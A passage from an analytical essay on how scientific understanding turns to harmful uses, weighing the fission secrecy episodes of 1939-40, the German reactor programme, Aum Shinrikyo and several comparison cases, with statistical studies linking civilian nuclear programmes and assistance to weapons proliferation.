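Weart, drawing on the French scientists' later recollections, found several other reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy in principle. The French could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to the pact, which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They hoped to develop nuclear power and might have trouble raising the money if others published first. They also thought that private copies would reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where scientists surely already understood the importance of chain reactions. Later in April, Joliot wrote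 to Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it would be effective only if it covered every laboratory capable of taking up the question.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the war office. Weart concludes that the French results triggered official research in both countries, and that Szilard's effort had come "within an inch of success".

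The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is doubtful. Few laboratories were equipped for the neutron experiment, so a pact might have gained some time. But Hahn and Strassmann had made the basic discovery in Berlin, and German physicists could eventually have measured the neutrons themselves. The Allies may have lost months because of publication, though nobody can say how many.

### What physicists held back in 1940

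After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. In the United States, publication continued freely for about a year after the failed pact, except for a few papers that their authors chose to withhold, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account released in 1945.

One of these was Szilard's own, finished in February 1940, in which he calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work. A second concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and graphite was the convenient candidate. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very low. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the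 figure secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, asked him to.

In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Weart writes that Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But in June Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, published their observation of the first step in this process, because they hadn't connected their work with fission.

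Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Within weeks the physicist Gregory Breit had arranged for American journals to send fission papers to a committee of physicists, who decided what to print. The government took no part. The system worked partly because nearly all important American physics papers passed through a handful of editors. It also worked because physicists who had opposed secrecy six months earlier accepted it as France collapsed.

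It is less clear how much this silence kept from anyone else. The historian Mark Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, credits the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker with arriving independently at Turner's idea that a reactor would produce material for nuclear explosives. The silence also led the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov to infer in 1942 that the Americans were working on fission in secret. He had noticed that the subject had disappeared from Western journals, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

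### From a memorandum to factories

Until 1940, physicists who considered an atomic bomb mostly thought it would need tons of natural uranium, which made a usable weapon seem remote. Otto Frisch, who had explained fission with Lise Meitner, and Rudolf Peierls were refugees working in Britain. In March 1940 they calculated that a far smaller amount of the rare isotope uranium-235 would be enough if someone could separate it from the rest of the uranium.

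In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) told the British government that Germany might already be developing an atomic bomb, since all the theoretical data bearing on the problem had been published. They also thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had made the connection, and they asked for secrecy because any rumour "may set a German scientist thinking along the right lines". They were describing what Bostrom later called an idea hazard.

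The new understanding gave physicists reason to think that a bomb was practicable, but nobody had built the plant to make one. Existing separation methods were slow, no one had yet applied them to uranium, and the two physicists admitted that they knew too little about large-scale chemical plant to estimate the cost reliably. They guessed that Klaus Clusius, who had invented what they considered the best method, would run any German plant. According to Walker, the Clusius method ran into unforeseen problems in Germany. Two of the best-informed people in the world had apparently underestimated how hard it was to turn a published technique into a working factory.

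Frisch and Peierls wanted the bomb mainly as a counter-threat to a German one, and thought it might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would probably kill large numbers of civilians. Five years later the United States used two bombs on Japan, which had no nuclear weapon to deter. The purpose of fission research had shifted from curiosity to deterrence, and then to use in war.

The memorandum led to a British committee whose report, in the summer of 1941, significantly influenced the American programme, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. Much of what followed was a matter of supplies. By May 1942 Fermi's group, now in Chicago, had a test pile of uranium and graphite in which k was 0.995. Here k is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before, so after n generations the original number has changed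 by a factor of

kⁿ

If each generation has 0.995 times as many neutrons as the one before, about 61 per cent remain after 100 generations. If the ratio is 1.005, there are about 65 per cent more than at the start. Raising the ratio by one per cent can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) attributes the improvement to the graphite's raw material, an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, rather than to a breakthrough in theory. The project also had first claim on American industry. A government board commandeered the production capacity of the largest graphite manufacturer within a week. Fermi's reactor sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942.

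Even then the Americans had only shown that a reactor could work. They still had to produce plutonium and enriched uranium on an industrial scale and turn them into weapons. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, puts the cost at $2 billion in 1945 dollars, a little under 1 per cent of what the United States spent on the war. According to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, the project directly employed more than 125,000 people at its peak.

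Baracca thinks that someone would have built the bomb in any case, but that without the war it might have taken twenty years. He says this in a footnote and gives no calculation. If he is even roughly right, understanding fission made the bomb possible, but the war largely determined when it was built.

### Whether withheld graphite results misled Germany

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, in Heidelberg, tested the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity and concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons to serve as a moderator. The German programme used heavy water instead, never had enough of it, and never built a working reactor. Werner Heisenberg, its best-known physicist, later blamed Bothe's measurement. In 1976 Weart suggested that the war might conceivably have gone differently if Fermi had published his figure for carbon's neutron absorption.

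Walker rejects the idea that the Germans chose heavy water out of ignorance. A colleague, Wilhelm Hanle, showed that impurities in the graphite had misled Bothe, and reported this to Army Ordnance, the office in charge. Its officials took the correction into account but still preferred heavy water, because graphite of the necessary purity seemed far too expensive and they could expand an existing heavy-water plant in occupied Norway.

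Park and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that Bothe's graphite was less pure than any Fermi had considered. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steel industry was severely short of all kinds of coke. On this account, Bothe misjudged carbon but was right that German graphite was impractical.

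According to their reanalysis, the American and German programmes both relied on the same wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Fermi's withheld figure for absorption was close to the modern one, but Park and colleagues think he almost certainly got it by mistake. It also matched Heisenberg's theoretical prediction from 1939, so publishing it in the spring of 1940 would have given German physicists a strong reason to suspect Bothe's graphite instead of carbon itself.

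That might have sent them looking for purer material about a year earlier than they did, but they would still have lacked the coke. The newer evidence therefore makes it unlikely that Fermi's silence kept Germany from building a reactor. The silence may still have had an effect elsewhere. Weart notes that Soviet physicists and the French physicists who escaped to Britain also neglected carbon, and we can't infer from German shortages what they might have done with the figure.

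Historians also disagree about how well the Germans understood bombs. After the war the Allies secretly recorded captured German physicists at Farm Hall, an English country house. *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, in Physics Today, reports that historians have generally taken the transcripts to support Walker's explanation that officials and scientists believed nobody could develop nuclear weapons in time to use them in the war. Some critics, several of them physicists, read the same transcripts as evidence of startling ignorance. If Walker is right, Germany had much of the understanding but lacked time and materials, whereas the critics' reading implies that part of the understanding was missing too.

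Wellerstein (2013) points out in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence even about how much it knew of the Allied effort. The failure is therefore also weak evidence that secrecy worked.

### Castle Bravo

The designers of the American thermonuclear test in 1954 had money, materials and more than a decade of weapons experience, but they still missed the lithium reaction that made the explosion two and a half times as large as they expected. Nielsen estimates that the excess alone was about 600 times the size of the Hiroshima explosion. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and caused deaths, though the number is still disputed.

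In 1946 physicists had investigated a worse possibility, that a thermonuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and had correctly concluded that it would not. But similar groups of experts made both judgements, and until the test nobody could tell from their confidence which one was wrong.

Castle Bravo was a weapons test, so it isn't a case of benign research turned to harm. But it shows that people can understand something well enough to make it work and still be unable to predict what it will do. This is a problem for the dial argument, which assumes that whoever learns to control a system can set it where they like. Someone who wants only destruction may need less understanding than someone who wants a specific, limited result.

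### Four shorter comparisons

Fission is unusual in its scale and timing. The cases below differ from it and from one another in how quickly the second use appeared and whether that use was harmful.

| Research | Purpose sought | Other use | Delay | What else was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticides, Germany, 1936 | Killing crop pests | Nerve agents | Months to military interest, about five years to large-scale production | A military sponsor and a secret factory |
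| Mustard gas, first used in war in 1917 | Injuring soldiers | Chemotherapy | About 25 years | Study of victims' blood, a related compound and willing patients |
| Number theory | Understanding whole numbers | Cryptography, including military codes | About two centuries from the mathematics to the method | Computers and the idea of a public key |
| Mousepox experiment, published 2001 | Controlling mouse plagues | Possible guidance for making a virus that defeats vaccination | None before the hazard was apparent | Further research, skill and intent; no known misuse |

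The insecticide case fits the dial argument best. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for compounds that would kill insects and found one that was dangerously poisonous to people. Its toxicity made it unsuitable as an insecticide but attractive to the army. The nervous systems of insects and people are chemically similar enough for one substance to attack both, so a search for stronger insecticides was likely to turn up human poisons. Germany produced nerve agents during the war but did not use them in battle, which suggests that a state may hold back even when it has the knowledge, the factory and the stockpile.

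Knowledge about mustard gas, a chemical weapon, instead led to a cancer treatment. After the First World War, doctors noticed that the gas had destroyed many of its victims' white blood cells. In 1942 Louis Goodman and Alfred Gilman, pharmacologists at Yale University who were studying chemical weapons for the American government, helped to arrange the treatment of a lymphoma patient with a related compound. His tumours shrank temporarily. Military secrecy about chemical weapons delayed publication of the results until 1946.

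In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that no one had "yet discovered any warlike purpose" for number theory or relativity, and that it seemed unlikely that anyone would for many years. The remark is often quoted as a plain mistake, but he was right about number theory until 1973. That year Clifford Cocks, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, used an eighteenth-century theorem to devise a form of public-key encryption, in which anyone can encode a message but only the intended recipient can read it. Three academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the same method a few years later. Banks and armies now rely on such methods, which most people would consider protective.

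Relativity appears to be the worse mistake, since the atomic bomb came five years after the book, but the connection between relativity and the bomb is looser than people tend to assume. Meitner and Frisch calculated the energy of fission from the electric repulsion between the fragments, then noted that the difference in mass would account for that energy.

The mousepox experiment itself revealed the hazard, before anyone had applied the result. The Australian researchers had wanted to make mice infertile, not kill them, and they published the result partly as a warning. Nobody is known to have misused it since. The case therefore supports the possibility claim but not the likelihood claim, although a real hazard could go unused for a long time if exploiting it takes skill. Biologists have since tried to act earlier, for instance by warning against mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image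 molecules) before anyone has made it.

Depth of understanding doesn't explain the delays well. Number theory is some of the deepest knowledge we have, yet its second use took the longest to appear. The transfer seems to have been quick when some institution was already looking for the second use. The German military took an interest in Schrader's compound within months, and Goodman and Gilman had a government contract to investigate the very substances that turned out to help. Fission was discovered while governments were preparing for war. These few cases can only suggest a pattern, but if it holds, the same discovery might be much more dangerous at one time than at another.

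### Aum Shinrikyo

Unlike the previous cases, Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed even though the group wanted to cause harm and had scientists and money. The cult is usually said to have had assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Seiichi Endo, who had done graduate work in virology, led the programme. Between 1990 and 1995, members tried several times to spread botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo.

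As far as anyone knows, these attacks killed nobody. In 1993 the cult released anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings, and neighbours complained about the smell. Doctors found no confirmed cases of the disease. Scientists later matched a sample from the site to a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

Endo and his colleagues had access to ordinary microbiology, which was available in any university library, but they seem to have lacked the practical judgement to recognise that what they had made didn't work. In a legitimate laboratory, outside colleagues would have been there to tell them. In a secretive group whose leader expected success, few people could. This may be a lasting handicap for such groups, though not for all of them.

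The cult's chemical programme had the same leader, money and motive, but it succeeded in making sarin, a nerve agent that Schrader's team had first produced in 1938. The cult's sarin attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about 20 people and injured thousands. Since leadership, funding and motive were the same, the difference in results probably came from the two technologies and the skills of the people working on each.

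This is still one organisation, and its failure could mean that biological weapons demand tacit knowledge that even trained and wealthy amateurs can't easily acquire, or that the cult was a few corrected mistakes away from a disaster. In the scarcest-ingredient model, a group can fail many times in a row and then suddenly succeed once someone supplies the missing piece. The cult also made its attempts more than thirty years ago, when biologists had far less equipment and ready-made help.

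### How much a case can settle

In the case of fission, the research clearly came before the wish for a bomb, whereas scholars disagree about which came first in India's nuclear programme. Fermi's group first bombarded uranium in 1934, and no government had a programme to build a nuclear bomb until after Hahn and Strassmann's result. The understanding created the intention, or at least gave existing military ambitions a new goal.

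The record is much less help in judging what would have happened otherwise. American intelligence officers recovered 394 reports from the German programme, yet after decades of study scholars still disagree about why Germany chose heavy water and how well its physicists understood the bomb. Few other cases will ever be as well documented. Simpler accounts, such as that one published paper armed an enemy or that one withheld paper saved a country, probably deserve less confidence than the account of the fission case, which even experts have revised since 1976.

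Comparisons within a case are more informative than the case histories alone. Germany and the United States began with much the same published physics, but their materials and spending differed enormously. Aum Shinrikyo ran two programmes that relied on different technologies within the same organisation. Both comparisons suggest that factors other than understanding often determine whether it leads to harm. Estimating how often it does would require a much larger set of cases, such as the civilian nuclear programmes that dozens of countries started after 1945.

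## Statistical studies of transfer between purposes

Most countries that took up nuclear technology after 1945 did so under a bargain in which governments that already had the technology would help others use it for electricity, medicine and research, and the others would promise not to build bombs with it. President Eisenhower launched the American version, Atoms for Peace, in 1953, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, extended the bargain to nearly every country. Article 4 of the treaty guarantees members the right to peaceful nuclear technology. This can include plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, and both kinds of plant can also make the material for a bomb.

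Nuclear safeguards check that governments keep their promise not to use nuclear material for weapons. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare the accounts with what they count and measure on site. Seals and cameras record whether anyone has moved material between visits. Safeguards work much better for declared material than for secret plants, and they cannot remove knowledge that a country's engineers have already gained.

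Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counted nine countries known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014). Seven of them gave it up well short of a weapon. Jenkins seems to have left out North Korea, which joined in 1985, later withdrew and tested a bomb in 2006. Even so, the number is small for a treaty with about 190 members, but it doesn't show whether help with civilian nuclear programs raised it.

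Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, sets out the usual reasons for expecting a link between nuclear energy and nuclear weapons. An energy programme trains scientists and produces plutonium as a by-product, which should make a weapons programme cheaper, and so more likely to start and to succeed. It also creates an establishment that might lobby for a bomb to increase its budget or prestige. And it gives a government an innocent reason to buy an enrichment plant, which would help an existing weapons programme. Researchers therefore count two outcomes separately: pursuit, when a government takes serious steps towards a weapon, and acquisition, when it gets one. Of these mechanisms, only the training concerns understanding in the strict sense, and none of the studies isolates its effect completely.

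### Agreements and technical projects

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, compiled data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements, signed from 1950 to 2000, to share nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one, especially if they also faced security threats. The link held even for help that looks innocuous, such as training nuclear scientists, and Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

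The result on training comes closest to a test of understanding, because a course in reactor physics provides knowledge without uranium or a factory. South Africa is an example of how such training could contribute to a weapons programme. According to Physics Today, the country had scientists in the 1950s who knew the theory but not how to run a nuclear programme. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, mostly in peaceful technology, and at least one of them went on to lead the country's Atomic Energy Board. South Africa later built nuclear weapons. Physics Today reports that nearly every successful nuclear state sent scientists abroad to train in its early years. Fuhrmann's comparison is stronger evidence than this pattern among successful states, because it includes countries that did not seek weapons.

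The weak point in this evidence is that governments choose which countries to help. In a separate article, Fuhrmann found that suppliers use nuclear aid to strengthen allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies. A country that receives a reactor because it shares an enemy with the supplier would have a reason to want a bomb even without the reactor.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied a single supplier, the IAEA, which runs technical aid projects as well as inspections. Using projects since 1972, they found that countries receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from uranium ore to used fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. This makes sense because the skills involved overlap most with bomb-making, while much of the agency's other aid goes to things like crop breeding and radiotherapy. But a government that already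 wanted a weapon would also ask for fuel-cycle help, which could explain the link too.

### Power reactors

Miller studied nuclear power stations, which are large and easy to see. He counted a country as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor running or under construction. By that definition, 28 countries had energy programmes and never pursued nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. Several of them, including Japan, Finland and both Germanys, had threatening neighbours.

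Seventeen countries pursued nuclear weapons between 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, and 2009. Ten of them had a nuclear energy programme at some point during the pursuit, but only five started the energy programme first: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Two of these five cases are doubtful. Iran had stopped work on its reactor by the time its weapons programme began. Argentina was the only one of the five with a reactor already running, but scholars disagree about whether it ever intended to build a bomb.

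The 28 countries are weaker evidence than they seem, because most countries without reactors never sought a bomb either. Miller therefore also compared rates, using every country in every year from 1954 to 2000. The numbers of programmes in the table are calculated from his percentages.

| Country's situation | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor running or under construction | 780 | about 4 | 0.51% |
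| Neither | 5,418 | about 11 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor running | 592 | about 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor running | 5,606 | about 14 | 0.25% |

Under the broader definition, countries with energy programmes started weapons programmes about two and a half times as often as countries without them. The p-value is 0.10, which means that if energy programmes made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Researchers usually look for one in twenty or less. Under the narrower definition, countries with energy programmes started weapons programmes less often, with a p-value of 0.70. The raw evidence for a link therefore rests on about four weapons programmes, including Iran's.

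Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which could help them build bombs for reasons unrelated to the reactors. To allow for this, Miller used logistic regression, which has roughly this form:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + bE + cX

Here p is the chance that a country starts a weapons programme in the following year, E is 1 if it has an energy programme and 0 if it doesn't, and X stands for other characteristics, such as industry, income, rivalries and alliances. An energy programme multiplies the odds of starting a weapons programme, p / (1 − p), by e to the power b, so it makes no difference if b is zero.

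He ran nine models, combining three measures of an energy programme with three sets of control variables. The estimate of b was negative in seven of them, and he could not distinguish it from zero at the usual 95 per cent level in any of the nine. In the model most favourable to a link, which adjusted only for time, the odds for countries with energy programmes were about 2.7 times those of other countries (p = 0.09). Leaving out Iran reduced the figure to about 2.1 (p = 0.26). With Iran included, the figure was 1.4 after he adjusted for industry and income. In that adjusted model, having an industrial base multiplied the odds by 7.24.

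Miller didn't adjust for cooperation agreements or treaty membership in these models because an energy programme might lead to weapons through them, and holding them constant would then hide part of the programme's effect. No link appeared, even though this choice made one easier to detect.

Still, 1.4 isn't negligible. A country with a 0.2 per cent annual chance of starting a weapons programme has about a 5.8 per cent chance of doing so within thirty years. Multiplying its annual odds by 1.4 would raise that to about 8.1 per cent, and nobody could reliably detect a difference of that size with some fifteen programmes in the dataset. Miller acknowledges this limit, but replies that a large effect should have produced large positive estimates, however uncertain, and that most of his are small and negative. This is a good answer to people who call ordinary power reactors "nuclear bomb starter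 kits", but it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

The data on acquisition are even more limited. Four of the nine countries with energy programmes acquired the bomb, compared with three of the eight without. North Korea is hard to classify because a foreign consortium briefly started building power reactors there. If it counts as having had an energy programme, the figures become five of ten and two of seven. Because reclassifying one country changes the difference this much, the figures are weak evidence for or against a link between energy programmes and acquisition.

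### Why the results seem to clash

Fuhrmann found that peaceful nuclear help leads to weapons, and Miller found that nuclear power mostly doesn't. Both could be right, because they measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) pursued weapons at some point. If one of these five signed its agreement before pursuing weapons, it counts as evidence for a link in Fuhrmann's study and against one in Miller's.

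Miller deliberately left out research reactors and general training. He writes that testing whether nuclear know-how in general is associated with weapons would be "close to tautological", since nobody can develop nuclear weapons without some of it. In the notation of the likelihood claim, if a bomb is impossible without the understanding, P(H | no U) is zero, so a single bomb anywhere makes P(H | U) larger.

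He is right about that comparison, but the objection has less force against Fuhrmann, who asked whether countries that received more help went further toward a bomb than countries that received less. The answer could have been no, just as better schools might not produce more forgers even though every forger can write. If governments that wanted a bomb could easily have learned what they needed without help, the agreements would have made no difference, and any correlation Fuhrmann found would have reflected only which countries the suppliers chose as partners.

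Together, the two studies leave unclear why training a few scientists seems to raise the risk when building an entire nuclear industry, which trains far more of them, seems not to.

### Detection and exposure to sanctions

Miller's explanation is political. He accepts that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also makes building one harder to get away with, because the programme attracts attention and gives other governments something to cut off. Small research programmes have both effects to a lesser degree.

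To test whether energy programmes attract attention, he used sixty declassified American intelligence assessments of fifteen countries that were pursuing weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 51.5 per cent of assessments when the country had no energy programme, but in only 14.8 per cent when it had one. The difference partly reflects more overestimates rather than better detection. Analysts overestimated the weapons programme in 48.1 per cent of assessments when the country had an energy programme and 15.2 per cent when it did not, so they were right about 37 and 33 per cent of the time, respectively. False alarms may not matter much for deterrence, since a government that others wrongly suspect of being close to a bomb still comes under pressure. The sample could be misleading because officials choose what to declassify.

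Iraq shows that a country without a nuclear energy programme could hide work towards a bomb. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable weapons programme there and judged that Iraq's chances of having a bomb by the 1990s depended on buying a reactor fairly soon. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, largely unnoticed, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War ended the effort.

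Countries with nuclear energy programmes are exposed to sanctions because they often rely on trade for reactors and fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran power reactors, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type, and companies from five countries designed and built most reactors. Among countries pursuing weapons, those with energy programmes faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of years, compared with 8.9 per cent for those without.

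Sweden's experience illustrates this dependence. Its government started a nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s, partly to produce plutonium for weapons as a by-product. By the early 1960s the heavy water in its reactors came from the United States, under an agreement whose spirit ruled out military use. Reactors that used ordinary water were cheaper, but they needed enriched uranium, which Sweden would also have to buy from the United States and which came with inspections. The United States kept the uranium's price low to encourage the switch. Sweden's reliance on these supplies gave the United States a way to prevent it from building a bomb.

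In 1977, Taiwan's officials discussed American demands over their nuclear work. Most thought Taiwan had to accept them, because reactors would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. But Taiwan also depended on American military protection, as did South Korea, which gave up its weapons programme at about the same time. Miller admits that friendly countries like these are easy cases for his argument.

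France, South Africa, India and Pakistan acquired the bomb despite having nuclear energy programmes. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, and it waived those against India and Pakistan when other interests came first. South Africa's leaders believed that sanctions would continue anyway because of apartheid. The threat of sanctions seems to restrain countries only when someone is willing to impose them. The United States may also have less to threaten with in future, since American companies had export contracts for only four of the sixty reactors under construction around the world in 2017. Miller thinks that Washington could apply other kinds of pressure, such as restricting access to its banks and markets.

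If he is right, his result is near zero because political pressure discourages countries from building weapons even as the technical knowledge makes building them easier, so the result is not evidence that understanding is harmless. In most fields, people don't need fuel deliveries to keep using what they have learned, so nobody could apply the same pressure.

The technical effect remains even when the political one keeps a country from acquiring weapons. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, 15 of which had energy programmes. He considers this outcome imperfect but much better than 21 more arsenals. Such countries could build weapons on fairly short notice, so the bargain appears to have spread the ability widely while limiting its use.

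### Countries that built centrifuges themselves

Peaceful nuclear help can add much only if countries would struggle without it. Many countries did not struggle to develop one important technology, the gas centrifuge, without help. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards, leaving the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235. Operators pass the gas through a series of machines until it is rich enough for a power station or, with more passes, for a bomb.

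Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. He concluded that nearly all states could now build the basic centrifuge, a 1960s design, without foreign assistance or controlled imports, because the design has stayed the same while ordinary engineering has improved. According to *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview, he and his colleagues also spoke to technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, and he thinks the technical barrier disappeared slowly during the 1970s and 1980s.

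Accounts of his numbers differ slightly. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, while Jenkins writes that 13 of the 20 built enrichment facilities without outside help. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but both come to about two-thirds.

The contractor Union Carbide had given the US Atomic Energy Commission a similar warning much earlier, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. The company said that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant for weapons, and would need help from more experienced countries only to build it sooner.

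Kemp's sample consists of countries that tried to build centrifuges, and countries are more likely to try if their engineers think they can manage it. His claim about "nearly all states" is therefore partly an extrapolation, though his point about improved engineering gives it some support. He also notes that countries need to know how to run a research and development programme, which hasn't become easier. Libya seems to have failed at this, and Iraq possibly did too. This tacit knowledge belongs to an organisation and is probably harder to buy than any one technician's skill.

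Kemp says that most countries with centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, did not build nuclear weapons. Their engineers had some of the most directly relevant understanding. Kemp attributes their governments' decisions against a bomb to good relations with countries that oppose proliferation, the absence of a serious threat and a general disapproval of nuclear weapons. He would keep controls on technology, which still limit access to better centrifuges, but put more effort into changing governments' reasons for wanting a bomb.

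Fuhrmann's finding that foreign help had an effect is odd if so many countries could manage alone. Help may have mattered less after the 1970s or 1980s, and comparing earlier agreements with later ones would test this. Alternatively, "without outside help" may mean without help on centrifuges, and some of the engineers may have trained in foreign laboratories under peaceful programmes. In that case, Kemp's and Fuhrmann's cases would overlap, with each describing a different stage.

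### What the Khan network delivered

A. Q. Khan was a metallurgist at Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* describes how, after India's nuclear test in 1974, he copied Urenco's centrifuge blueprints and took them back to Pakistan. He later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea with plans and parts made for enriching uranium. One would expect such deliveries to speed up a weapons programme if anything could.

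Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), argues that they did the opposite. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages. In diffusion, new users gain access to it. In adoption, they get it working. In integration, they change their existing systems to fit it, and in stabilisation, other countries act to contain or reverse the result. He thinks most of the difficulties come after diffusion, the stage that people who worry about the spread of technology tend to concentrate on.

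Pakistan had trouble putting Khan's centrifuge plans to use. They were incomplete and inaccurate, left out the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials and tolerances, and described a machine that Urenco had already abandoned. The machine was hard to build, with several rotor sections joined by flexible bellows. Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge with a single rotor, but dropped it for Khan's design and had to change all its enrichment plans. Montgomery cites an estimate from Kemp that the Pakistani design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for simple designs developed domestically.

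The paperwork Iran's engineers had for their centrifuges left out tacit knowledge they needed. According to Physics Today, many of the centrifuges lost balance and, in the words of the head of the country's atomic agency, "turned to powder". Technicians had assembled them with bare hands instead of fabric gloves, and traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a rotor turning at least 60,000 times a minute. The engineers worked this out themselves, losing centrifuges and probably weeks of work, so the missing knowledge delayed them but did not stop them.

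At the stabilisation stage, the network was easier to stop because all its customers needed the same parts, so intelligence agencies knew what to look for. By 2000 American and British agencies knew that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a cargo of centrifuge parts from the factory and had the ship carrying it intercepted. Libya then gave up its programme. Montgomery calls the net effect of the spread of centrifuges a success for nonproliferation.

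That seems too generous. Pakistan has nuclear weapons. By 2014 Iran had 19,000 centrifuges, according to Jenkins, and its first machines were based on Khan's design. North Korea chose a better Pakistani model and learned to make the parts itself. Its first bomb used plutonium, but it probably used centrifuges to enlarge its stockpile.

The comparison of six years with two also doesn't isolate the effect of the plans. A harder machine takes longer to develop whoever designed it, and governments that look for a shortcut often have the weakest industry, as Montgomery himself points out. The best evidence that the plans caused delay is Pakistan's abandoned design, because it shows what the same country would otherwise have attempted. But nobody can know whether that machine would have worked within two years. A cautious conclusion is that stolen plans helped Khan's customers much less than people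 feared, which fits the scarcest-ingredient model if those customers were short of skill and industry rather than designs.

This may help explain the puzzle about training. The agreements that Fuhrmann studied often put scientists to work beside experienced colleagues, which is how people acquire tacit knowledge. Khan's customers received mostly documents and components. If that difference matters, a research visit could do more than a stolen blueprint to spread the ability to build a weapon, while looking far less alarming.

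Montgomery expects a similar pattern with 3D printing. Design files are easy to send, but users still need skill, good machines and special metal powders, some of which governments already control. This forecast is based on precedent and depends on the skill remaining hard to obtain.

### Papers and patents

In fields that governments watch less closely than nuclear technology, researchers can use patents to estimate roughly how often understanding gained for one purpose is used for another. Patents cite the earlier work they draw on or resemble, so researchers can trace an invention back to a paper and sometimes to the grant that funded it.

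In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat (2017) traced 27 years of grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, to later patents. About 10 per cent of grants led directly to a patent, but about 30 per cent produced an article that a later patent cited. Basic research was not systematically more or less likely than applied research to be cited. If deeper understanding has more uses, we might expect patents to cite basic research more often, though "basic" in a grant database is at best a crude measure of depth.

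*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Sampat, Li and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined whether research results stayed with their original purpose. Most NIH institutes specialise in a disease or a part of the body, so each grant has an official target. About half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted.

They also separated the effect of money from the promise of the field. Committees organised by scientific topic score the applications, but the institutes pay for them, each working down its own list. Of two equally good applications, one can win a grant because it is on a shorter list. Some research areas therefore get more money for reasons unrelated to their prospects, which is close to the random assignment that nobody can arrange for reactors. An extra $10 million led to between two and three more patents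 by companies.

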